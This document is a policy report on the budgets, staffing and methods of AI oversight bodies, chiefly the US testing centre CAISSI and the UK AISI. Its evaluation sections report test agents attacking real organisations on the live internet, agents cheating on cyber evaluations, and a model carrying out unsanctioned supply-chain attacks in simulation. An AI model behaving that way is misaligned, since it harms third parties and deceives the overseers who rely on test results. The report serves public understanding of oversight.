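# Government funding for AI oversight: whether public bodies have the money, staff and expertise to audit and monitor advanced AI

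## What does overseeing advanced AI require of a public body?

AI oversight means that public bodies test, audit and monitor artificial intelligence systems and their developers, and correct them where the law allows. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A handful of companies build these models and know far more about them than any official does. Governments began to set up specialised testing bodies in 2023. The UK government justified its own in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, arguing that good policy and regulation would be impossible until governments understood the technology better.

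Three public bodies are central to this work. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after release. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

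CAISSI has had three names in three years, which makes documents about it hard to trace. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The present name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had appeared by 12 October in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The order uses the existing legal definition of AI to define Super Intelligence,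 as Giella (2026) noted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so the new term does not add any systems to the centre's remit. The British AISI changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025 and kept its initials, but in American documents from before June 2025, "AISI" often means the American body.

### Four tasks and what they consume

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Building one takes many hours of skilled work. In November 2024, AISI put the work of building its test suites at "thousands of hours". Running an evaluation also takes computing power, and using too little distorts the results. When AISI raised the usual caps on how much computing an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) may use during a test, both the measured capability and the apparent speed of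 progress changed. A body that can afford only short runs may therefore underestimate what a developer's model can do.

An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, records and practices. It may include evaluations, but much of it is reading and interviewing, so the main costs are staff who understand how a laboratory works and lawyers who can settle what the auditors may see. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists records that governments could collect in confidence: how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems subvert controls, how a company divides its computing power among uses, and what share of research spending goes on capital. An office holding these records needs security good enough to protect trade secrets.

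Monitoring means following systems after release and keeping track of incidents. This work is continuous, so it needs permanent analysts and a steady supply of data. A cheap way to do it is to rely on the press. For example, the entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) in the OECD's international incident monitor consists of an AI-generated summary of news coverage and a short explanation of why the story counts as an incident or hazard. This kind of monitoring misses anything journalists don't report. AISI has tried a more direct method. It analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to find out what tasks the agents perform.

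Enforcement means using legal powers to demand documents, order changes and impose penalties. The main expense is legal work, because investigators must gather evidence that survives a challenge from a company with excellent lawyers. A test result good enough to publish in a blog post may not stand up in court. Technical staff are still needed to explain the evidence.

Chan and colleagues call the ability to do all this "oversight capacity", which covers both understanding (enough expertise) and the means of control (labour and monitoring tools). They were writing about oversight of AI research, much of it inside companies, but their warning that an organisation can have this capacity and still not use it also applies to governments. Estimating how much the capacity would cost is a separate problem.

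### One model through an oversight cycle

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July, a week after the release, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

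The cycle starts with access to the model, which Western companies usually grant by agreement. AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that allow it to test models before public release, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. CAISSI's agreements are voluntary too, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies on testing the model and to give outside testers recommended security controls for the riskier runs. At this stage a public body needs negotiators, lawyers and a few engineers.

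The depth of a public body's access to a model matters as much as whether it has access at all. For their comparison, AISI and CAISI tested closed American models with the system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Switching off a closed model's safeguards requires the developer's help. The testers ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of the specifics of its hosting setup, a limit that more money might not have removed. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

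The next step is to design tests, and for Kimi K3 most of that work was already done. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A public body can report within a week only if it or someone else has already paid for tests like these.

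The testers then gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the simulated network, with up to 100 million tokens for each (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). One model could therefore use up to a billion tokens on one test. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in June, averaged 11. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which gives control of the target, while the strongest models managed it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

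Runs like these need a secure environment, as AISI found out within days. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in another of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports 19 separate instances in 10 of 122 runs, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. AISI learned of it when its security monitoring flagged data leaving the test environment through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Both models were in configurations that customers cannot buy, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Access to such configurations makes a test informative but also more dangerous to run. The next week, MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic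 incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that AISI had changed its evaluation protocols. On 1 October AISI said it still had security work to do, so secure facilities are a running cost.

After the runs, somebody has to review the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent did. A score alone can mislead, because an agent that reaches the answer by a trick may not have shown the skill the test was supposed to measure. On 21 July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Long runs produce more text than people can read line by line, so AISI has built software, including Inspect Scout and Transect, to help its staff find the passages worth their attention. These tools save hours, but judging the transcripts still requires people who know both computer security and AI.

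The last step is to report the findings and, where needed, act on them. AISI and CAISSI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had initial access, but noted that their simulation had no active defenders. They did not recommend what Moonshot or either government should do next. A cooperative developer can act on the findings itself. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes companies using AISI's results to strengthen their safeguards.

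Even then, test results can be less useful if they come late. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, rated Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it keeps more reliably to what its developers and users intend. On 28 September, AISI published a new evaluation in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two findings can both be true because the tests differ, which is a good reason to pay for a second set of tests. But this result became public 25 days after the release.

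### Three kinds of public body

AISI and CAISSI are testing institutes without legal powers. They can measure and advise, but AI companies share their models and details voluntarily, and the institutes cannot compel a company that refuses. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts this with the American car-safety regulator, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets national standards.

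The AI Office is a regulator with legal powers. It shares enforcement of the AI Act with the rest of the Commission and institutions in the member states, including the market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act's rules on AI systems within each country. This arrangement works only if these bodies coordinate and have adequate capacity, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). Regulators of this kind need a legal department, as well as everything a testing institute needs unless they can borrow it.

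Sector agencies oversee AI as part of an older remit. Medicines regulators have to assess diagnostic software, and car-safety regulators self-driving cars. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, the UK relies on its existing sector regulators for AI, while the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and leaves much to agencies with powers from older statutes. These agencies have legal authority and know their industries well, but their spending on AI is hard to count because the same inspector may examine both algorithms and brake pedals.

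A country can have good testers who lack the power to compel anyone, while its regulators have strong powers but may be unable to run a test. Some public bodies are limited more by money, and others more by law.

### Overseeing developers and overseeing the government's own AI

Many official reports on "AI capacity" assess whether government departments buy and use AI responsibly, rather than whether public bodies can oversee advanced AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten oversight and advisory groups in *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). Most of the requirements concern agencies' own adoption of AI. One, for example, requires the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency, to create an AI centre of excellence. The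 ten groups deal with AI in the federal government, and neither they nor the requirements provide staff to test a frontier model.

The same goes for training schemes and hiring drives. Learning to buy a chatbot safely gives an official a useful skill, but it has little to do with auditing the company that built the chatbot. One office sometimes does both kinds of work. For example, NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration evaluate AI at the point of purchase. Staff time spent on that agreement goes to testing AI, but it mainly serves the government as a customer.

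### How to read a budget figure

An American budget figure may be an authorisation, which is a law that permits spending up to some sum, or an appropriation, which is the separate act that provides the money. If Congress authorises $50 million for an office and appropriates $10 million, the office has $10 million. News stories about bills often give the authorised amount.

Staff figures need similar care because they may count full-time equivalents (FTEs), people or approved posts. One FTE is one full-time job's worth of staff time, so five people who each give one day a week to AI count as one FTE but five in a headcount. A count of approved posts may include empty ones.

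One-off funding suits things that a body buys once, such as a secure room or a first batch of computers. Salaries, most computing bills and the cost of rebuilding tests that newer models have made obsolete recur every year. Prabhakar and colleagues argue that funding has to continue after a government has announced its strategy. A grant of £20 million over four years provides £5 million a year and then ends. Budget years also differ, with the US federal year running from October to September, the British year from April to March, and the EU year from January to December.

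Some resources never appear in a body's budget. AISI has priority access to national supercomputers, which is very valuable to a testing institute but can't be spent on salaries. It also gives grants to outside researchers, and that money does not pay for its own tests.

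## How is a funding gap measured?

A funding gap is the difference between what a public body has and what its assigned tasks would cost. Budget documents show how much money the body has, though careful readers may count it differently. Nobody publishes the cost of the tasks, so analysts estimate it. Some list the tasks and price each one. Others compare the body with a similar one abroad, with regulators of other industries, or with what AI companies spend. For CAISSI, these approaches produce estimates from $26 million to about $2 billion a year.

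### Pricing the tasks

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published an estimate of the cost of CAISI's work. The institute took the centre's tasks from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement of the renamed centre, and sorted them into four workstreams. It then estimated the staff each workstream would need, after talking to people at leading evaluation organisations and looking at staffing in similar bodies.

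The institute priced two versions of the centre. A limited CAISSI, costing $26 million a year, would set baseline standards and run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. It would work little with industry or other countries. An equipped CAISSI, costing $84 million, would carry out every task on the list. It would test more models more often, work with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects and lead in international standards bodies.

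The institute put CAISSI's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, which leaves a gap of $11 million or $69 million, depending on the version of the centre. The list of tasks is also open to dispute because, as the institute notes in a footnote, the Action Plan's recommendations do not bind agencies. Someone who thinks CAISSI should leave international standards to another body would exclude that work and calculate a smaller gap.

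The institute based its estimate of staff costs on a salary of $195,200, the top step of the highest ordinary federal grade in Washington in 2025. It multiplied this by 1.8 to cover other employment costs, because NIST's internal operations cost 1.78 times its salaries in fiscal 2025. Each employee therefore costs about $351,000 a year. At that rate, the four workstreams correspond to 10, 70, 39 and 29 people, or 148 in all.

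| Step | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | about 10 people | $3.5 million |
| Develop tests and standards | about 70 people | $24.6 million |
| Monitor AI and run tests | about 39 people | $13.7 million |
| Share findings, shape standards, work with industry | about 29 people | $10.2 million |
| Support staff | one for every 6 to 10 others | $5.2–8.7 million |
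| Overhead | 10% of all staff costs | $5.7–6.1 million |
| Contracts and grants | 10% of staff costs plus overhead | $6.3–6.7 million |
| Computing | 8% of staff costs plus overhead | $5.0–5.3 million |
| Total | | $74–79 million |

The institute's steps therefore add up to $5–10 million less than its headline figure of $84 million. To reach that figure with the same percentages, CAISSI would need about 36 support staff, or one for every four specialists, instead of the 15 to 25 that the stated ratios imply. The institute also calls $84 million a minimum in its summary ("at least") and a maximum in its appendix ("up to"). Its later *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* again recommends "at least" $84 million. It is safer to treat the figure as a central estimate, with a margin of perhaps $10 million on either side even if its assumptions are right.

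Some of those assumptions are questionable. The multiplier of 1.8 already includes NIST's running costs, so the extra 10% for overhead may count some of them twice. Without that 10%, the estimate falls from $84 million to about $76 million. The institute also applied one salary to everybody, which it acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior engineers. It may also have underestimated staffing, because it expected finished tests to last "many years" before needing major updates, so that the people who built them could move on to running them. That looks optimistic, since the strongest American models already come close to finishing AISI's simulated network attack, which leaves little room to measure their successors. If CAISSI has to keep rebuilding its tests, the 70 people in the largest workstream will never be free for other work.

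*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a paper from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the centre would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. If Congress spread the set-up money over five years, the yearly cost would be $98–210 million. The paper assumes 80 to 150 technical staff, fairly close to the Institute for Progress's 148 specialists. Most of the difference between the two cost estimates comes from the centre's proposed tasks, which are to give emergency warnings to the President, pay for research on making AI reliable, and own a computing facility that can withstand attacks by foreign states.

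Official funding requests are also cost estimates, and they can cover quite different work. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (Robusto, 2025) urged Congress to give NIST the extra $47.7 million it had requested for its AI work. That request covered NIST as a whole, so it can't be compared with the $84 million for CAISSI without first working out which tasks the two sums share.

### If pay or computing costs more

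Staff costs make up most of the Institute for Progress's total because it calculated everything else as a percentage of them. Working back from the $84 million total gives about $71 million for staff and overhead, $7 million for contracts and just under $6 million for computing. The table below shows the effect of raising pay and computing costs separately. Contract costs rise with pay, as in the institute's method, but computing costs do not, because a processor costs the same whoever operates it.

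| Change in assumption | Total per year |
|---|---|
| None | $84 million |
| Staff cost 25% more | $104 million |
| Staff cost 50% more | $123 million |
| Computing costs 5 times as much | $107 million |
| Computing costs 10 times as much | $135 million |
| Staff cost 50% more and computing 5 times as much | $146 million |

A 50% rise in staff costs is easy to imagine, because CAISSI competes for engineers with the companies it tests. Whether a fivefold rise in computing is realistic depends on what an evaluation costs.

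### What evaluations cost

Prabhakar and colleagues cite a more than 280-fold fall, between late 2022 and late 2024, in the cost of querying an AI system at a fixed level of performance. A public body could now repeat a 2022 test on a model of 2022 quality for almost nothing. Public testers, however, want to know what the newest models can do, so they have to pay the prices charged for those models.

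The cost of running the same test varies widely between models. *CFAgentBench* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that handle construction companies' finances. Each model attempts its forty tasks five times, which uses about 10 million tokens. This cost between $0.78 and $2.98 on open-weight models. At list prices, the same number of tokens would cost about $12 on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, $35 on Sonnet 4.6 and $57 on the larger Opus 4.8. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers would cost even more.

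Tests have also become longer as models have become able to work for longer. An attempt at one of those finance tasks takes about 51,000 tokens, while the limit for each of Kimi K3's attempts at the simulated network was 100 million, roughly 2,000 times as high. Token prices have to fall enormously to offset an increase of that size. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to test how well agents adapt to news, cost about $50 a run with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. The researchers bought subscriptions for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 at roughly $220 a month because they expected metered access to cost perhaps ten times as much.

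An evaluation usually needs more than one run. *EarlyEval* (2026) estimates that running one agent through a software-engineering benchmark once costs a few hundred dollars, and a development cycle may need dozens of runs. A person or another model then has to grade the answers. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, the runs cost $1,812 at the higher of the prices considered. Grading, which included preparing marking criteria, checking sources and judging the answers, cost another $1,131, or 38% of the total. These figures exclude the staff time needed to review transcripts.

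Spending less on test runs can also change the result, as AISI's experience with computing caps showed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used Inspect, AISI's testing software, to cap spending on each attempt at a cybersecurity task. It measured how success rates rose with spending, which suggests that an attacker with more money than the tester may succeed more often.

Better methods can reduce the cost of testing. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) describes a way to choose among many software agents by giving each a short trial, then spending the rest of the budget on the promising ones. On one well-known coding benchmark, this met the researchers' target for a good choice at 6.6% of the cost of testing every agent fully. Public testers face a similar choice when they look for the software set-up that brings out a model's highest ability, so the method could help them. The method helps less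 with the final measurement. The paper also found that 27 of 35 apparent gains in accuracy from more expensive agents were too uncertain to count as real.

At these prices, the Institute for Progress's computing budget looks adequate for ordinary testing. Ten attempts at the simulated network would cost about $5,600 at Opus 4.8's list price, assuming the finance benchmark's mix of tokens and that each attempt used its full allowance. Just under $6 million would pay for about a thousand such sets. But the budget looks much too small if CAISSI has to run secret models on its own secure machines. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced processors, which is tiny by the standards of AI training, but it wants a level of security that it says no existing data centre provides. The high set-up cost comes more from protection against theft than from the number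 of processors.

### Comparing similar bodies

Comparing CAISSI with the UK's AISI avoids most of this guesswork, because AISI is a working institute with a known budget. Even so, journalists have reported different ratios. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISSI's budget was about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at "almost six times" CAISSI's.

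ABC News and Transformer are both right, because they use different American figures. AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. ABC News divided that by the $10 million that Congress provides each year, which gives a ratio of 8.6. Transformer divided it by $15 million, which gives 5.7. The larger figure includes $5 million a year from a $10 million loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal government technology.

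The right baseline depends on the purpose. CAISSI had $15 million to spend in fiscal 2026, but that year ended on 30 September and the loan was due to run out with it, so $10 million is the better figure for what the centre can count on. Measured from $10 million, the gap to an equipped CAISSI is $74 million instead of $69 million. The Federation of American Scientists gives another ratio, "roughly one-tenth", and lists AISI's initial £100 million beside CAISSI's yearly $10 million. The £100 million was start-up money and should not be compared with an annual budget.

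Comparing budgets also overstates the staffing gap between AISI and CAISI. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, a much smaller multiple than either funding ratio. The gap in computing is wider than the budgets suggest, because AISI has access to national supercomputers.

More fundamentally, nobody has established that Britain's AISI has enough money. If it is underfunded, an American centre with the same budget would be too. The comparison also isn't an independent check on the Institute for Progress's figure, because the Institute for Progress looked at AISI's staffing when it made its estimate and took its ratio of specialists to support staff partly from AISI.

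### The $850 million claim

The United States is much larger than the UK, so some analysts compare shares of government spending instead of amounts. The Institute for Progress calculated that CAISI would receive $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its total government budget on it as the UK spends on AISI. This calculation doesn't depend on exchange rates, because the UK share is a percentage, but it depends heavily on how "total government budget" is defined.

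The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official forecaster, expects public spending of £1,449 billion in 2026-27, including £555 billion for departments' day-to-day costs (*Brief guide to the public finances*, 2026). US federal spending was $7.40 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years* (Burns, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projected in *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) that $1.88 trillion of that year's spending would be discretionary, meaning that Congress sets it each year. The CBO's figures also imply a gross domestic product (GDP) of about $31.9 trillion.

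| What AISI's £66 million is a share of | What the share applies to in the US | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK departments' day-to-day and capital spending, about £675 billion | Federal discretionary spending, $1.88 trillion | $184 million |
| All UK public spending, £1,449 billion | All federal spending, $7.40 trillion | $337 million |
| All UK public spending, £1,449 billion | Federal, state and local spending, about $12.4 trillion | $567 million |
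| UK GDP, about £3,180 billion | US GDP, about $31.9 trillion | $663 million |
| UK departments' day-to-day spending, £555 billion | All federal spending, $7.40 trillion | $880 million |

Only the last row comes near $850 million, and it compares unlike things. The British spending total leaves out pensions, welfare payments and debt interest, whereas the American one includes Social Security and interest on the federal debt. The smaller British total makes AISI's share look larger. The institute may have reached its number this way. Choosing a different year changes little. *Public spending statistics* (2026) puts UK spending in 2024-25 at £1,290.6 billion. With that figure and federal spending of $7.01 trillion in fiscal 2025, the second row becomes $358 million.

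Each of the other rows has a flaw. British departmental budgets include £212 billion for health and social care, but American discretionary spending excludes Medicare, the health programme for older people. The federal figure of $7.40 trillion omits most of what states and cities spend from their own taxes, while the British total includes local councils, so the third row is probably the fairest reading of the institute's words. It relies on an OECD estimate, relayed by the Cato Institute, that all levels of American government together spend 39% of GDP. The OBR warns that the OECD defines spending somewhat differently from British statistics.

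The institute's general point still holds, since even the lowest result is twelve times CAISSI's $15 million. But the method has little to do with how much funding oversight needs. Testing a frontier model costs the same in a large country as in a small one, and a country that doubles its pension spending has no more models to test.

### Comparing regulators of other industries

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, is part of the Commerce Department, like CAISSI. A Senate bill would give the bureau $414.2 million for fiscal 2027, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is 41 times CAISSI's $10 million. The amount is still only a proposal, since Congress has yet to settle the year's budgets and a stopgap law funds the government until 11 December 2026, according to the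 Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

The ratio of 41 is weak evidence of a funding gap, because export control and model testing are different jobs. The bureau enforces rules on a great many exporters, while CAISSI has no rules to enforce. If Congress gave CAISSI powers to investigate and punish, the centre would need lawyers and investigators too, and the bureau's budget would become a much better guide to its needs.

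What other regulators spend on single activities is a more useful comparison than their total budgets. An analyst could put the cost of an export investigation, an on-site inspection or a contested penalty into a task-by-task estimate for an AI regulator. A regulator's total budget also depends on how many companies it covers and on decades of decisions by legislators.

Comparisons with unrelated spending are common too. The Institute for Progress notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, and less than the Department of War spends in an hour. These comparisons are meant to show that the country can afford an equipped CAISSI, but they don't show whether CAISSI needs the money.

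### Comparing oversight with industry spending

Private investment in AI in the United States reached $109.1 billion in 2024, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. CAISSI's $10 million is about 9 cents for every $1,000 of that. The comparison is relevant to oversight because companies with so much money can outbid an overseer for staff and release models faster than it can test them.

This ratio is a poor way to calculate a gap, though. Prabhakar and colleagues put private investment in the UK at $4.5 billion, so AISI has about $19 for every $1,000 invested there, some 200 times CAISI's rate. To match that, the United States would have to give CAISI about $2.1 billion a year. The British rate is high mainly because the UK has few large AI developers, while AISI spends much of its effort on American models. Relative to American investment, AISI has about 79 cents per $1,000.

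The investment figures also cover AI in general, including companies that will never build a frontier model, and they are two years older than the budgets. Even with perfect data, oversight costs need not rise in step with investment. Doubling the money spent on training a model does not double the work of testing it, unless the model gains more abilities that need tests. The ratio is more useful for estimating what companies could afford to pay towards oversight than what oversight would cost.

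### Whether the money works

All four methods measure what goes into oversight rather than its effects. A centre could receive the full $84 million, fill every post and still have no effect on how companies build or release their models. Prabhakar and colleagues make the same distinction, scoring national AI policies on what they provide on paper and not on how successfully they are enforced.

There is some evidence about results. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none from CAISSI. This difference can't simply be credited to AISI's larger budget, because what gets listed depends on the testers' access and what everyone agreed to publish, as well as on the quality of the testing. Transformer also reports that CAISSI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days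 before the US government restricted it, but that the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. More staff would not have given CAISSI a role in making it.

A direct measure would count the serious flaws testers found before release and how many of those the developer fixed, and would track which flaws the testers missed and others discovered later. The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar for its enlarged centre, which would report performance figures to Congress every year. After three years, the Government Accountability Office would assess whether the centre was effective and adjust its scope and resources, and a separate National Academies study would judge the quality of its science.

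## How well funded is the United States' AI testing centre?

Congress has given CAISSI about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. In 2026 the White House asked for nearly three times as much, and a Republican congressman who sponsors the main bill on the centre said it needs about ten times as much. By early December 2026 Congress had approved neither sum. CAISSI was running on a stopgap law that continues the previous year's funding, and the loan that had supplied a third of its money was due to run out by then.

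### The budget since 2024

In 2024 Senator Chuck Schumer announced an appropriation of up to $10 million to establish the centre (Goldman, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, 2026). Congress funded agencies for all of fiscal 2025 through a continuing resolution, a law that keeps spending at roughly the previous year's level. CAISI received $10 million again that year and the same in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The table also shows the Technology Modernization Fund loan, split equally between fiscal 2025 and 2026.

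| Fiscal year | From Congress | Loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | up to $10 million | none | up to $10 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| 2026 | up to $10 million | $5 million | up to $15 million |
| 2027, White House request | $28 million | none | $28 million |
| 2027, stopgap law to 11 December 2026 | about $10 million a year | none | about $10 million a year |

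A continuing resolution extends appropriations but does not renew loans, so unless NIST found a replacement for the loan, CAISI began fiscal 2027 on 1 October with a third less money than a year earlier. If the fund requires repayment, the money will come out of later budgets.

### What "up to $10 million" permits

Congress passed the fiscal 2026 spending bill in January 2026. Its statement on how agencies should divide the money, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, requires NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Up to $10 million of that is for CAISI.

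Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole and a maximum for the centre. NIST could spend $6 million on CAISSI and $49 million on AI research in its other laboratories and still follow the wording. It could not, on its own authority, give the centre $20 million by taking it from the other laboratories. Agencies also need the appropriations committees' approval before they cut a programme listed in the statement or move its money elsewhere. This rule gives CAISSI some protection, but it's unclear how much, because Congress set only a maximum for the centre's funding.

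In practice, NIST seems to use the full amount. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of June slides by two NIST officials, puts the centre's current funding at $11.0 million, about $1 million above the ceiling. The slides do not explain the extra money, which may come from NIST's general research budget.

The White House can also stop agencies from spending what Congress appropriates. In a "pocket rescission", the president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress has to act. Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, wanted a restriction on the practice in the August 2026 stopgap deal, but the deal left it out, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). CAISI is an unlikely target while the White House is asking Congress to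 give it more money.

### The request for fiscal 2027

The White House's request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal. The Institute for Progress gives the requested total as $27 million. Both figures probably describe the same $17 million increase, added to NIST's $11 million baseline in the first case and to the $10 million that Congress provides in the second.

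The request would bring the centre's funding just above the $26 million that the Institute for Progress estimated for a limited version of the centre, and to a third of the $84 million it estimated for a fully equipped one. The limited version would do little work with industry or other countries, but NIST plans a broader role for the centre with this money. It would lead American testing of commercial AI systems, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats. It would also analyse advanced Chinese models, assess the overall state of AI progress and promote the adoption of American AI around the world.

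The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026), and the bill went to the full House two days later as *H.R. 8845* (2026). It would give NIST $725.4 million for laboratory research, which is $3.8 million less than the White House requested and, according to the committee's Democrats, $119 million below the fiscal 2026 level. NIST's slides give no separate figure for CAISSI under the House bill, but any increase would have to fit within that smaller research budget.

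The Senate Appropriations Committee released five of its bills on 12 November. According to the committee's summary, the bill covering the Commerce Department would give NIST $1.1 billion. The summary again lists no separate amount for CAISI, though it includes NIST's work on AI among the reasons for the money. The White House had requested only $854 million for NIST, so both chambers' committees would reverse part of the overall cut. In the House bill, however, the money above the request goes to a programme that helps small manufacturers and to local projects chosen by members of Congress, neither of which pays for testing AI.

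Neither bill had become law by early December. At $10 million a year, CAISSI receives about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Congress will probably pass another continuing resolution. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, expected it to last until February or March, and the White House had reportedly suggested 31 March. By that date, half the fiscal year will be over and CAISSI will have received about $5 million at the present rate. Even if Congress then approved the whole request, the centre would have six months left in the fiscal year to recruit people and buy computing.

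In a continuing resolution, Congress can make exceptions to flat funding, known as anomalies. The White House has already sent Congress a list of the anomalies it wants. Trapnell mentions extra money for defence, the Golden Dome missile shield and fighting wildfires, among other priorities, but doesn't mention CAISI. An anomaly of a few million dollars would be the quickest way to replace the loan.

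### Work and staff

CAISI's workload grew in 2026 while its appropriation stayed the same. In early May it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before and after release and do related research. Goldman reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased advanced models.

From fiscal 2024 to early May 2026, CAISSI's appropriations and loan totalled roughly $34 million, assuming the money arrived evenly through each year. If the centre had spent all of it on those evaluations, each would have cost less than $850,000 on average. The true average must be lower, because CAISSI also works on standards and guidance. The number of evaluations is a weak measure of output, though, because a few days of questions to a chatbot and a month-long attempt to draw out a model's hacking ability could each count as one.

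The White House could add much more to the workload. In May its chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said officials were studying an order that would require AI models to be proven safe before release, as new drugs are. A body that had to clear every frontier model would need to test them all without delay. By September the administration had taken a gentler approach, with President Trump asking the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. None of the current budget proposals includes money for CAISI to monitor them.

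NIST's budget slides do not give CAISI's staff numbers, but the Institute for Progress's cost assumptions allow a rough estimate.

| Annual budget | Staff it would support |
|---|---|
| $10 million | about 22 |
| $15 million | about 33 |
| $28 million | about 61 |
| $84 million | about 184 |

CAISI could have more staff than this if it borrows people from other agencies or universities, or pays less than the institute assumes. On the institute's assumptions, the centre would lose about 11 posts without the loan. Even a small centre needs different specialists to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats, so a few resignations can leave it without anyone who knows one of these subjects well.

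### Turnover of directors

The centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left shortly after President Trump took office in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Collin Burns, a former member of Anthropic's technical staff, became director in April 2026, and the administration dismissed him within days. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. At the time, Anthropic was in court against the administration, which had labelled it a national security threat after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. The reports Goldman cites do not establish whether that dispute led to the dismissal.

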